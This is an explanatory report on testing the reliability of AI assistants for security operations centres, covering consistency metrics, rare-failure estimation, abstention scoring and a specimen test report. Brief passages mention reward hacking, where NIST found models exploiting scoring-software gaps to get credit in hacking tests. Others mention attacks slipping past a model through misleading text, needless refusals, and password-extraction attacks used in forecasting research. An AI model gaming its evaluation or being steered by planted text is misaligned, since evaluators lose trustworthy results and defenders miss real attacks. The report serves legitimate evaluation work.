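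In the threat-intelligence test by Hamzić and colleagues, five models ran the graph-only design, and those with higher average scores always gave fewer answers that scored near zero. This is partly because near-zero answers lower the average. But the graph-only design had just as many near-zero answers as text retrieval, despite its higher average. In this test, the average was therefore a better guide to choosing a model than to choosing a design.

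### Measuring reliability over two years of models

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The models were released over about 24 months, the latest in May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in the rest. Neither benchmark concerns security, and the study excludes deliberate attacks.

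Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data or made tools fail. They calculated twelve measures in four groups:

| Property | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains after tool faults, format changes and reworded instructions |
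| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The formula for consistency of outcome is:

Outcome consistency = (1 / T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at task t. A task contributes 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do.

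Two agents can have the same accuracy and very different consistency. An agent that always succeeds at the same nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth has a consistency of 1, while an agent with a 90% chance of success at every task has a consistency of 0.64 over many runs. Rabanser and colleagues prefer the first agent because engineers can find and fix a stable set of failures. But in a SOC, an attacker who discovers a stable failure can exploit it every time, whereas running the less consistent agent again might catch an attack it missed by chance.

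The safety score is:

Safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

A judge model rates severity as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Rabanser and colleagues leave this score out of their overall reliability score, which averages the other three properties. They argue that including it would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1%. They treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint, much like the limits on failure in the third position.

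However, their safety score is itself an average. The agent in their example would score 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor violation on 4% of tasks. A SOC would learn more from the number of violations at each severity level, which they also publish.

### What improved and what did not

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Even the newest models often succeeded at a task on one run and failed on another, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

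Newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates more closely than older models' did. But it became better at separating right answers from wrong ones only on τ-bench, not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models were worse. An assistant that reports 95% confidence in every verdict and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but an analyst can't use its confidence scores to find the wrong 5%.

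The newest models committed far fewer violations on τ-bench, and most of the remaining ones were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common.

The small gain in overall reliability is weak evidence that severe failures persist, because the overall score leaves out safety, which is the property closest to severe failure and one of those that improved most. The evidence of this improvement is also limited, because five runs of 26 tasks are too few to reveal rare violations.

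Most models also coped well with tool faults, but the test was mild. In Rabanser and colleagues' procedure, the software triggered a fault on 20% of calls, then made up to three recovery attempts with successive success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, so only about 2% of calls would have ended in a fault. One in 50 of those, or about one in 2,400 of all calls, returned an empty result, the kind that led Tsegai and colleagues' triage agents to close attack alerts.

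Rabanser and colleagues also consider the objection that capable enough models will be reliable anyway. They agree that an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are far from that and that researchers will keep writing harder benchmarks. The point about harder benchmarks applies less to a SOC, where alerts get harder if attackers adapt but not just because models improve.

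### Newer models under a zero-error rule

Chatterjee (2026), in *DARMOK*, tested more recent models on British cryptic crosswords, in which every clue is written to mislead the reader. At the Times Crossword Championship, a grid with a single wrong or blank square ranks behind every perfect grid, however fast the solver was. Chatterjee gave each model the seven puzzles from the October 2026 championship three times, with one full 30-clue puzzle per request.

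| Model | Perfect grids (of 21) | Wrong clues (of 630) | Blank clues | Runs with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Claude Fable 5 | 19 | 0 | 60 | 2 refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 | 1 | 120 | 3 timeouts, 1 server error |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15 | 0 | 180 | 6 exhausted budgets |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 89 | 53 | Not broken down |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the oldest of these models, got 89 clues wrong. The other four together got one clue wrong and left 360 blank, all in 12 runs that returned nothing. Gemini 4 Argon solved 15 grids perfectly and returned nothing for the other six, so its 71% average reflects empty runs rather than mediocre solving.

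In those six runs, Argon kept reconsidering one or two difficult clues until it had used its budget of 32,768 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) without starting its answer. Doubling the budget on the three hardest puzzles removed the problem. Argon then solved 268 of 270 clues, and its two errors were the same wrong word for the same clue in separate runs. Claude Fable 5's refusals came from its provider's safety filter. Chatterjee attributes them to harmless uses of words such as "executed" and "shot".

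GPT-6 Astra's 21 successes in 21 runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 13%, or 35% if we count the seven puzzles instead of the runs. Astra was also slow on a harder type of crossword. In 20 runs alongside Chatterjee's main system, which took 10 to 18 minutes, Astra finished first only three times. It returned errors in three runs and was still working when the main system finished in the other 14.

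Timeouts, exhausted budgets and server errors could affect a SOC that uses the same services. Refusals may be more common in security work because logs contain real attack code. Safeguards blocked most of Cisco Talos's early attempts with Fable.

The near-absence of wrong answers on crosswords is harder to apply to a SOC. Every crossword clue has an answer, so a model never has to abstain, and letters from crossing words expose many mistakes. Alerts have no such built-in check, so a model that almost never enters a wrong word in a crossword may still dismiss a real attack.

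### Deadlines, fallbacks and backups

A deadline limits the damage from a long search, but the right deadline depends on the model. Chatterjee found that when Gemini 3.1 Pro took between 90 and 180 seconds on a clue, only 38% of its answers were right, although its median stated confidence was 99%, so stopping it at 90 seconds lost little. Claude Fable 5 still produced useful answers between 90 and 150 seconds, so Chatterjee set its deadline at 150 seconds.

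The designer also has to decide what happens at the deadline or when the retries run out. Falling back on a faster system can turn a harmless failure into a harmful one. If the graph-only design had switched to text retrieval after a minute on the GoAnywhere question, the analyst would have received a version number that the reports did not support. A better fallback can abstain, as the hybrid did when Hamzić and colleagues asked for the severity score that was missing from their reports. It answered "I don't know" after 15 seconds, while the graph-only design returned nothing after 520 seconds.

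Smaller requests also limit the damage from a failure. When Chatterjee's system, Darmok, sent clues separately, a refusal or loop could affect only one clue instead of 30. A SOC can likewise send each alert in its own request instead of in a batch.

A backup from another provider protects against outages. Darmok used Gemini 3.1 Pro as its main model, with three models from Anthropic and OpenAI as backups. During the live championship final, Google's service slowed sharply, and Gemini timed out on 23 of 30 clues in the first round of requests. The backups supplied 17 answers that Gemini had not, and Darmok completed a perfect grid in 6 minutes 52 seconds, more than three minutes faster than the human champion. When Chatterjee replayed the recorded responses without the backups, the system had only 13 answers after two rounds.

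Ordinary tests had not shown this benefit. On 16 test puzzles, Darmok solved 461 of 463 clues whether it had all three backups or only one. Chatterjee found something similar when testing two recovery steps on 1,204 clues from daily puzzles. Removing either step reduced the number of clues solved by 4 or 5, but removing both reduced it by 99. A SOC that tests its safeguards by removing one at a time on a normal day could easily conclude that it needs none of them.

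### When an assistant should abstain

An assistant can abstain at the right time only if it has some sign that its answer may be wrong, and stated confidence sometimes provides one. In the championship final, Claude Fable 5 proposed wrong answers to two clues with confidence scores of 78 and 82, and Darmok rejected both because its threshold was 85. The same method would have been useless for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reported at least 90 for 99.8% of its answers.

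Requiring an explanation can also help. With a minimal prompt, 90.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were right, but it timed out on 15.3% of clues. With a fuller prompt that required it to explain how each clue worked, 98.5% of its answers were right, but it timed out on 25.1%. Chatterjee suggests that the model kept searching for an explanation when it would otherwise have guessed. Someone researching an attacker for a weekly report would probably accept more missing answers in exchange for fewer wrong ones, but an analyst during an incident might not.

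In triage, abstaining means escalating the alert. Tsegai and colleagues' redesigned system, which did not close an alert solely because a search found nothing, missed far fewer attacks than the earlier designs.

### How much a second design helps

Another option is to ask two designs the same question. Hamzić and colleagues found that the critique design gave near-zero answers to 11.7% of questions and the hybrid to 4.8%. If those failures were independent, both designs would fail on:

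0.117 × 0.048 = 0.0056, or 0.56% of questions

The observed figure was 0.9%, probably of one model's 660 questions. That would be about 6 questions instead of the expected 3.7, a difference small enough that it could be chance. When a score of 15 or less counts as a failure, the published overlap implies that both designs failed on about 1.5% of questions, compared with 0.9% if failures were independent. Both comparisons suggest mild clustering. Misses clustered more strongly among the five triage designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested.

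But a SOC cannot get a failure rate of 0.9% just by installing both designs, because that figure assumes a selector that always picks the better answer. Hamzić and colleagues could identify the better answer from scores based on reference answers, which a SOC does not have for new questions.

Exactly one design fails on (11.7 − 0.9) + (4.8 − 0.9) = 14.7% of questions. If a selector picks the better answer on a share s of those questions, then:

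Failure rate = 0.9% + (1 − s) × 14.7%

Choosing at random gives a failure rate of 8.25%, which is worse than using the hybrid alone. The selector has to be right on more than about 73% of these questions to improve on the hybrid, and if it is right on 90%, the failure rate is 2.4%. Stated confidence may not be reliable enough to select answers this way, because it separated right from wrong answers poorly on GAIA.

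A more practical approach is to send the question to an analyst when the two answers disagree. Analysts would probably have to review at least 15% of questions, and this would not catch errors that both designs share. Even models from different companies can agree on a wrong answer. Two of Darmok's models independently answered "rabbets" to a clue whose answer was "rabbity".

The critique and hybrid designs also share a database, so both fail when it lacks a fact they need. Few of the test questions could reveal such gaps, so the 0.9% figure mostly leaves out these joint failures.

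### Faults with known repairs and failures that persist

Endless retries, exhausted budgets and service outages are engineering faults. Software can detect them without knowing the right answer, by measuring time, counting tokens or checking for a missing response. Fixes for all three have worked in tests or live use. Refusals can be handled similarly when another model will do the task, though a SOC can't control its provider's filters.

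Software can catch only some invented facts. It can check whether a version number appears in the retrieved reports and withhold the answer if it doesn't, but it can't as easily determine whether a number that does appear belongs to a different product.

Missed attacks are the hardest failures to remove, because the software cannot distinguish a wrong decision to close an alert from a correct one. Better instructions and investigation rules can make them much rarer, as they did in the redesigned triage system, but that system's test contained almost no alerts from the later stages of an intrusion. More reasoning effort did not reliably make results more consistent in Cisco Talos's test. Stronger models help, but misleading text still got some attacks past Gemini 4 in Canale's experiments.

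An assistant can also have far fewer near-zero answers without making fewer convincing errors, the kind an analyst is least likely to notice. The hybrid had far fewer near-zero answers than the critique design, but it gave clear answers without adequate support on 11.7% of questions, compared with 9.7% for the critique design.

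## How to measure and report severe failures

Although almost any test will reveal a failure that occurs on 11.7% of questions, most won't reveal one that occurs once in 10,000 answers. A SOC that sets a limit on such a rare failure has to work out how many test cases it needs to check that limit.

### How many cases a limit requires

If an assistant fails with probability p on each case, and the cases are independent, its chance of getting through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean test rules out, at 95% confidence, any p that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains possible satisfies:

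(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives the "rule of three":

p ≈ 3 / n

If a test of 300 cases produces no failures, it rules out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases with no failures. A single failure in n cases raises the upper bound on the rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a test plan that allows for one failure needs about 47,000 cases to rule out the same rate.

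Only cases where the failure could happen count towards n. An assistant can miss an attack only on an attack alert. If 2% of alerts come from attacks, a limit of 1 missed attack per 10,000 alerts equals 1 per 200 attack alerts, and 600 attack alerts with no misses are enough to check it. This conversion depends on the base rate, so a SOC should also state its limit as a share of attacks.

The cases must also be independent. Asking 300 questions 100 times each produces 30,000 answers, but if the assistant always succeeds or always fails on a given question, the test provides only as much evidence as 300 cases. Similarly, the 225 attack alerts used by Tsegai and colleagues provide far less evidence than 225 separate attacks would, because nearly all of them came from two scans.

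### The uncertainty in a measured rate

When a test does contain failures, the tester can calculate an interval around the measured rate. The hybrid threat-intelligence design correctly refused 38 of 50 unanswerable questions, or 76%. Wilson's method, which works well for small samples, gives the limits as:

(r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here r is the measured rate, 0.76, n is 50, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval is roughly 63% to 86%. The graph-only design refused 22 of the 50, which gives an interval of 31% to 58%, so even this small test is enough to distinguish the two designs. But a SOC can't tell from it whether the hybrid refuses two-thirds of such questions or five-sixths. Narrowing the interval to about 5 points either side would take around 280 questions.

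NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduces a report that separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions that the test did not include. Testers often confuse the two. A SOC needs an estimate of the second, because its analysts will ask questions that weren't on the test. The confidence interval for that estimate has to account for the choice of test questions as well as for chance in the answers.

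### Testing hard cases more often

A random sample of real queries contains few of the hard ones. A tester can include more of them on purpose and then correct for it, as in this invented test:

| Query type | Expected share of real queries | Test questions | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| Hard | 5% | 500 | 100 | 20% |

The assistant failed on 105 of 1,000 questions, or 10.5%, but that figure only reflects how the tester built the test. To estimate the rate in daily use, the tester weights each group by its expected share:

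0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%

The SOC needs both the overall failure rate of 1.95% and the 20% failure rate on hard queries. The overall rate is the better guide to an ordinary month, but it depends on a guess about the mix of queries. If hard queries rise to 20% of the total, perhaps because analysts are working on an unfamiliar attack, the overall rate becomes 4.8%. Readers can recalculate it for a different mix only if they have the failure rate for each group.

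How many cases each group should get depends on the purpose. The classic rule for estimating the overall rate most precisely, set out in *TS-Neyman* (2026), is to make each group's number of cases proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its results. In the example, that means about 825 ordinary questions and 175 hard ones, with a standard error of 0.36 points. The standard error is 0.42 points for a sample in the expected proportions and 0.43 for an even split. But the even split measures the failure rate on hard questions more precisely, with a standard error of 1.8 points, compared with 5.7 for the sample in the expected proportions, which has only 50 hard questions.

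For common errors, careful allocation of test questions across groups improves estimates only slightly. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports tests on a general-knowledge benchmark. Allocating questions by group size reduced the squared error to about 91% of that from plain random sampling, and also accounting for variability within each group reduced it to about 84%.

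The gain can be much larger when failures are rare and concentrated. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million runs. They then examined three small models' errors on school arithmetic problems whose names and numbers could be changed. In one problem, about jugglers' golf balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

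Their method starts with a small number of runs, learns which values go with failures and samples those values more often. It then multiplies each failure by a weight:

Weight = probability of the case in normal use / probability of the case in the test

If the test makes a case 50 times as likely, a failure on that case counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. For the same precision, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling in the best result, but only 3.7 times fewer in another setting. Kim and colleagues also found that two models with more than 99.9% accuracy on the same problem had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%, a 2.4-fold difference.

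A SOC can't expect savings of that size, because the arithmetic problems had a known list of possible values, while nobody can list every form an attack may take. The researchers also left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to study. If the tester never samples the kind of case that causes a failure, weighting the results can't account for it, so Kim and colleagues always include some cases from the ordinary distribution of inputs.

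*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes a model more prone to fail and collects one batch of its answers. It then estimates the original model's failure rate from that batch in two ways, by reweighting and by extending a trend. The two estimates rest on different assumptions, so a large gap between them is a warning that at least one may be wrong. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged. Their software pauses partway through many answers and devotes more computation to continuing those that seem likely to end in failure.

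### Forecasting failures from a smaller test

All these methods have to produce failures to count them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how close each query comes to failure. A query that causes a failure once in 1,000 runs will probably look harmless in a test that runs it once. A tester can detect the risk by running the query many times or by reading the probability of the bad answer directly from the model.

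The next step is to rank the queries by risk and see how fast the highest risks grow. The method assumes that, at the high end, the risk p of the riskiest query in n follows:

−ln p = K / nᵇ

The software fits K and b to the ten riskiest queries in the test. In the invented example below, −ln p falls by a quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold, from 9.2 to 6.9, 5.2 and 3.9.

| Riskiest query in | Chance that it causes a failure | Source |
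|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on prompts asking Claude models for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their test sizes, forecasts of the single riskiest query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. That accuracy is good for such a long extrapolation but too imprecise to show whether an assistant meets a set limit. An assistant with a forecast failure rate of 0.02% could have an actual rate of 0.2%, a difference that would decide whether many SOCs accept it.

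In triage, the equivalent risk would be the chance that the assistant closes a particular attack alert. A SOC could run each test alert through the assistant 100 times and look for those it closes once or twice.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, May 2026) examines why these forecasts go wrong. They can be noisy, since the line depends on only ten queries, and the trend can change beyond the range tested. The most dangerous cause is a rare kind of query missing from the test, because the forecast then covers only the other kinds and comes out too low. The researchers tested 11 models on toxic prompts from real users, measuring the chance that a reply would start with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for every model.

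They responded by training the model to make its worst risks easier to forecast. Their software repeatedly splits a large set of prompts into a small "test" and a large "deployment", uses the test to forecast the worst risks in the deployment, and adjusts the model to reduce the forecast error. A model can become more predictable by failing more evenly. In a run without safeguards and with a fixed split, the forecasts improved, but the highest chance of the failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore ignores adjustments to a prompt's score that would raise its risk.

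In the main language-model experiment, the model had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary training against leaks. Both reduced the worst risk by about the same amount. In a second experiment, where an agent crossed a grid with traps, ordinary training improved the forecasts just as much as the new training did. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the method cut the error by a factor of 3.2.

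The largest model had 8 billion parameters. A SOC that rents a commercial model can't retrain it this way, and the training also needs examples of the rare prompts. A new attack technique, a changed log format or a new model version would make the forecast unreliable because the test contained nothing like it. A high forecast is a good reason to reject an assistant or test it further, but a low one can't replace the 30,000 clean cases.

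### Scoring abstention

Plain accuracy gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess might be right and costs nothing if it is wrong, so an assistant always does at least as well by guessing as by abstaining. A better rule gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −c for a wrong answer. An assistant that is right with probability p expects to score this by answering:

p − c × (1 − p)

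The expected score from answering is above zero only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). With c = 9, answering is worthwhile only above 90% confidence. With c = 0, the rule becomes plain accuracy, and answering is always worthwhile.

| On 100 answerable questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Score with c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that always answers | 85 | 15 | 0 | 85% | −50 |
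| Assistant that abstains when unsure | 78 | 2 | 20 | 78% | 60 |

The second assistant scores higher when c is above about 0.54, so a SOC would prefer the first only if a wrong answer did little harm. The same arithmetic applies to triage. If a missed attack does as much harm as 500 needless escalations, the assistant should close an alert only when the chance that it is harmless exceeds 500/501, or 99.8%.

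An assistant that refuses every question scores 0, which beats the −50 scored by the one that always answers. The tester therefore also has to count needless refusals, which are refusals of questions that could be answered from the available data. A 76% rate of correct refusals is impressive if the assistant needlessly refuses only 5% of answerable questions, but the rate is worthless if the assistant refuses answerable questions just as often. If a needless refusal also does harm, the tester can deduct *a* points for it. The confidence threshold for answering a question that the assistant knows to be answerable then falls to (*c* − *a*) / (1 + *c*), or 80% with *c* = 9 and *a* = 1.

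### Deadlines and missing answers

To score an assistant against a deadline, the tester sets a time limit before the test and counts any reply that exceeds it as a timeout, however good the reply is. The tester should also publish the response times so that a SOC with a different deadline can use the results.

An average is a poor summary of those response times. If 98 replies take 10 seconds and two take 39 minutes, the mean is 57 seconds, a wait that no analyst experienced. The median and the 95th percentile are both 10 seconds, and only the 99th percentile, at 39 minutes, reflects the long searches. Even if only 1% of queries have a long wait, an analyst who asks 20 questions in a shift has an 18% chance of at least one.

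Measuring the 99th percentile of response time requires a large test. With 100 replies, the result depends on the slowest one or two, while with 1,000, about ten are slower than the 99th percentile. If the software stops a run at two minutes, the tester should record the run's time as "over two minutes", because leaving it out would make the slowest assistants look faster than they are.

Missing answers distort accuracy in the same way. For example, an assistant might receive 1,000 queries and get 800 right and 40 wrong. The provider's filter blocks another 90 replies, 40 arrive in a format that the software can't read, and 30 are late. Dividing by the 840 usable replies gives 95.2%, but the analysts got a right answer only 80% of the time. A second assistant that answers every query and gets 900 right would look worse at 90%, despite giving more right answers. The denominator should include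 blocked, malformed and late replies, as well as crashes, which Elastic leaves out of its quality score.

### Failures that the test itself creates

Malformed replies need checking because the fault may lie in the scoring software. Garware and Zisad (2026) describe an extreme case in *When the Ruler is Broken*. They had trained a small language model to classify security log entries. Their scoring software searched for the label "THREAT_TYPE", but the model wrote "Threat Type", so the software found no answers and reported 0% accuracy on 50 entries. A more tolerant program reported 76% accuracy on the same outputs.

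The model also rated the severity of each threat in a single word, which both programs could read, and accuracy on severity was 58% with both. This confirms that the zero came from the software. The 76% is less certain, because the tolerant program also accepted detailed labels such as "SQL injection - union" as matches for a broader category, and Garware and Zisad did not measure how often it accepted a wrong answer.

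An earlier version of the model had scored 68% with the strict method. The researchers retrained it with the same settings, and the score fell to zero because the new version wrote its labels differently. A SOC that updates its model could have the same failure in daily use if its live software reads replies as strictly as the test did. The failure would affect analysts even though the model's classifications were mostly right. The tester should therefore publish both how often the model was right and how often the SOC's own software obtained the right answer from it.

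Errors can raise the published accuracy of such systems as well as lower it. NIST has found models looking up answers on the internet during hacking tests and exploiting gaps in the scoring software to get credit without doing the task. Garware and Zisad are therefore too generous when they recommend treating published accuracy as a lower bound until someone checks the scoring.

They also propose at least 20 examples per type of threat and, usefully, a note on whether failures in a weak category were wrong, empty or unreadable. Twenty examples are enough to expose a broad weakness, but 20 without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 14%. The paper's intervals need checking, because the 0% to 60% it gives as a Wilson interval for categories with none right out of four comes from the exact binomial method. Wilson's formula gives 0% to 49%. Only one of the 50 entries was harmless,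 so the test shows almost nothing about false alarms.

Judge models create a similar problem for rare failures. Suppose an assistant invents one answer in 1,000, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of good answers as invented. The judge then raises about 10 false flags per 1,000 answers, so only about one flag in 11 is genuine, and the measured rate is about 11 times the true rate. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises testers to compare automatic grades with human judgements on a representative sample. Such a sample would contain hardly any severe failures, so to measure these, people should read every flagged answer and a sample of those that passed.

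### A specimen report

The figures below are invented and describe an assistant that answers threat-intelligence questions and triages alerts. The tester asked each of 1,000 questions once, with a deadline of 120 seconds, but let late runs continue for up to an hour to measure how long they took. A real report would begin with the model version, prompt, tools, log sources and test dates.

| Question type | Expected share | Asked | Right | Wrong | Refused | Blocked, malformed or late |
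|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 55% | 400 | 372 | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| Several facts | 30% | 300 | 252 | 15 | 21 | 12 |
| Counts and lists | 10% | 100 | 70 | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Unanswerable | 5% | 200 | – | 26 | 164 | 10 |
| All | 100% | 1,000 | 694 | 61 | 209 | 36 |

Of the 36 missing answers, 12 were blocked by the provider, 9 were malformed and 15 were late. The triage test used 600 attack alerts and 2,000 harmless ones. Any alert that didn't get a readable verdict in time went to an analyst. The next table gives the main results, counting correct refusals as correct replies.

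| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Right replies, expected mix | 87.5% | 85.4–89.5% |
| Wrong answers, expected mix | 4.4% | 3.2–5.6% |
| Wrong answers to unanswerable questions | 26 of 200 (13.0%) | 9.0–18.4% |
| Correct refusals | 164 of 200 (82.0%) | 76.1–86.7% |
| Needless refusals | 45 of 800 (5.6%) | 4.2–7.4% |
| Usable-answer rate (readable and on time, including refusals) | 964 of 1,000 (96.4%) | 95.1–97.4% |
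| Median time | 7 seconds | 6–8 seconds |
| 99th-percentile time | 310 seconds | 105–1,150 seconds |
| Missed attacks: early scouting | 1 of 300 (0.3%) | 0.1–1.9% |
| Missed attacks: password guessing | 2 of 150 (1.3%) | 0.4–4.7% |
| Missed attacks: later stages | 6 of 150 (4.0%) | 1.8–8.5% |
| Needless escalations | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) | 2.3–3.8% |

The report then describes the worst cases:

- The assistant closed an alert about an administrator account that an intruder had created. Its searches found nothing because a log source had stopped working.
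- It named a safe version of a product when none of the reports gave one.
- It searched for 41 minutes for the members of an attacker group and returned nothing.

For a SOC that accepts misses on at most 5% of later-stage attack alerts, this result isn't enough to show that the assistant qualifies. It missed 4.0%, but the upper end of the interval is 8.5%. If the measured rate stayed at 4.0%, the tester would need about 1,800 such alerts to bring the upper end down to 5%.

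Scores by question type are also useful. With c = 9, the assistant scores 0.80 per question on single facts and −0.56 on counts and lists. The SOC would be better off if the assistant refused every count or list question, but the 87.5% figure for right replies doesn't show this. The same table could include a tail average over the worst 1% of cases once the SOC has assigned a loss to each failure.

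### How the specimen compares with NIST's guidance

NIST's most relevant guidance is a voluntary draft, AI 800-2, on automated tests of language models. NIST released the draft for comment in January 2026 through *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It covers choosing a test, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was still citing the draft as the fuller guide.

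Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's reporting practices. The draft recommends that testers quantify uncertainty, consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals, and qualify their claims. It lists releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice and says that assessments of high-stakes risks may focus on the worst case.

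The specimen follows the advice on uncertainty but leaves out transcripts and results for individual questions, which would let a buyer check whether the scoring software created any of the failures. Security logs are often confidential, so a vendor may have to share them privately or use synthetic ones.

The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further. They recommend reporting worst-case outcomes and the distribution of severity alongside the average, running each task several times, and varying the wording of instructions. They are promoting their own framework, which underlies the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, but their advice on severity would fill the largest gap for a SOC. The specimen includes only one run of each question, so it can't show whether the 26 wrong answers to unanswerable questions would recur or whether the errors would fall on different questions next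 time. Running a few hundred of the questions five times each would show this.

NIST's newer drafts deal with other parts of the problem. In August, NIST (2026) announced a framework that testers can adapt to each use when assessing the real-world effects of AI systems. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI stands for super intelligence, was released for comment on 24 November. It covers how much a system adds to what people can do, which is closer to Microsoft's trials with analysts than to a test of the assistant alone.

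According to the Princeton comment, testers should also state whether a person will check the system's work. The specimen's 4.0% miss rate on later-stage attacks is for the assistant alone, so the report should state whether analysts will review the alerts the assistant closes.
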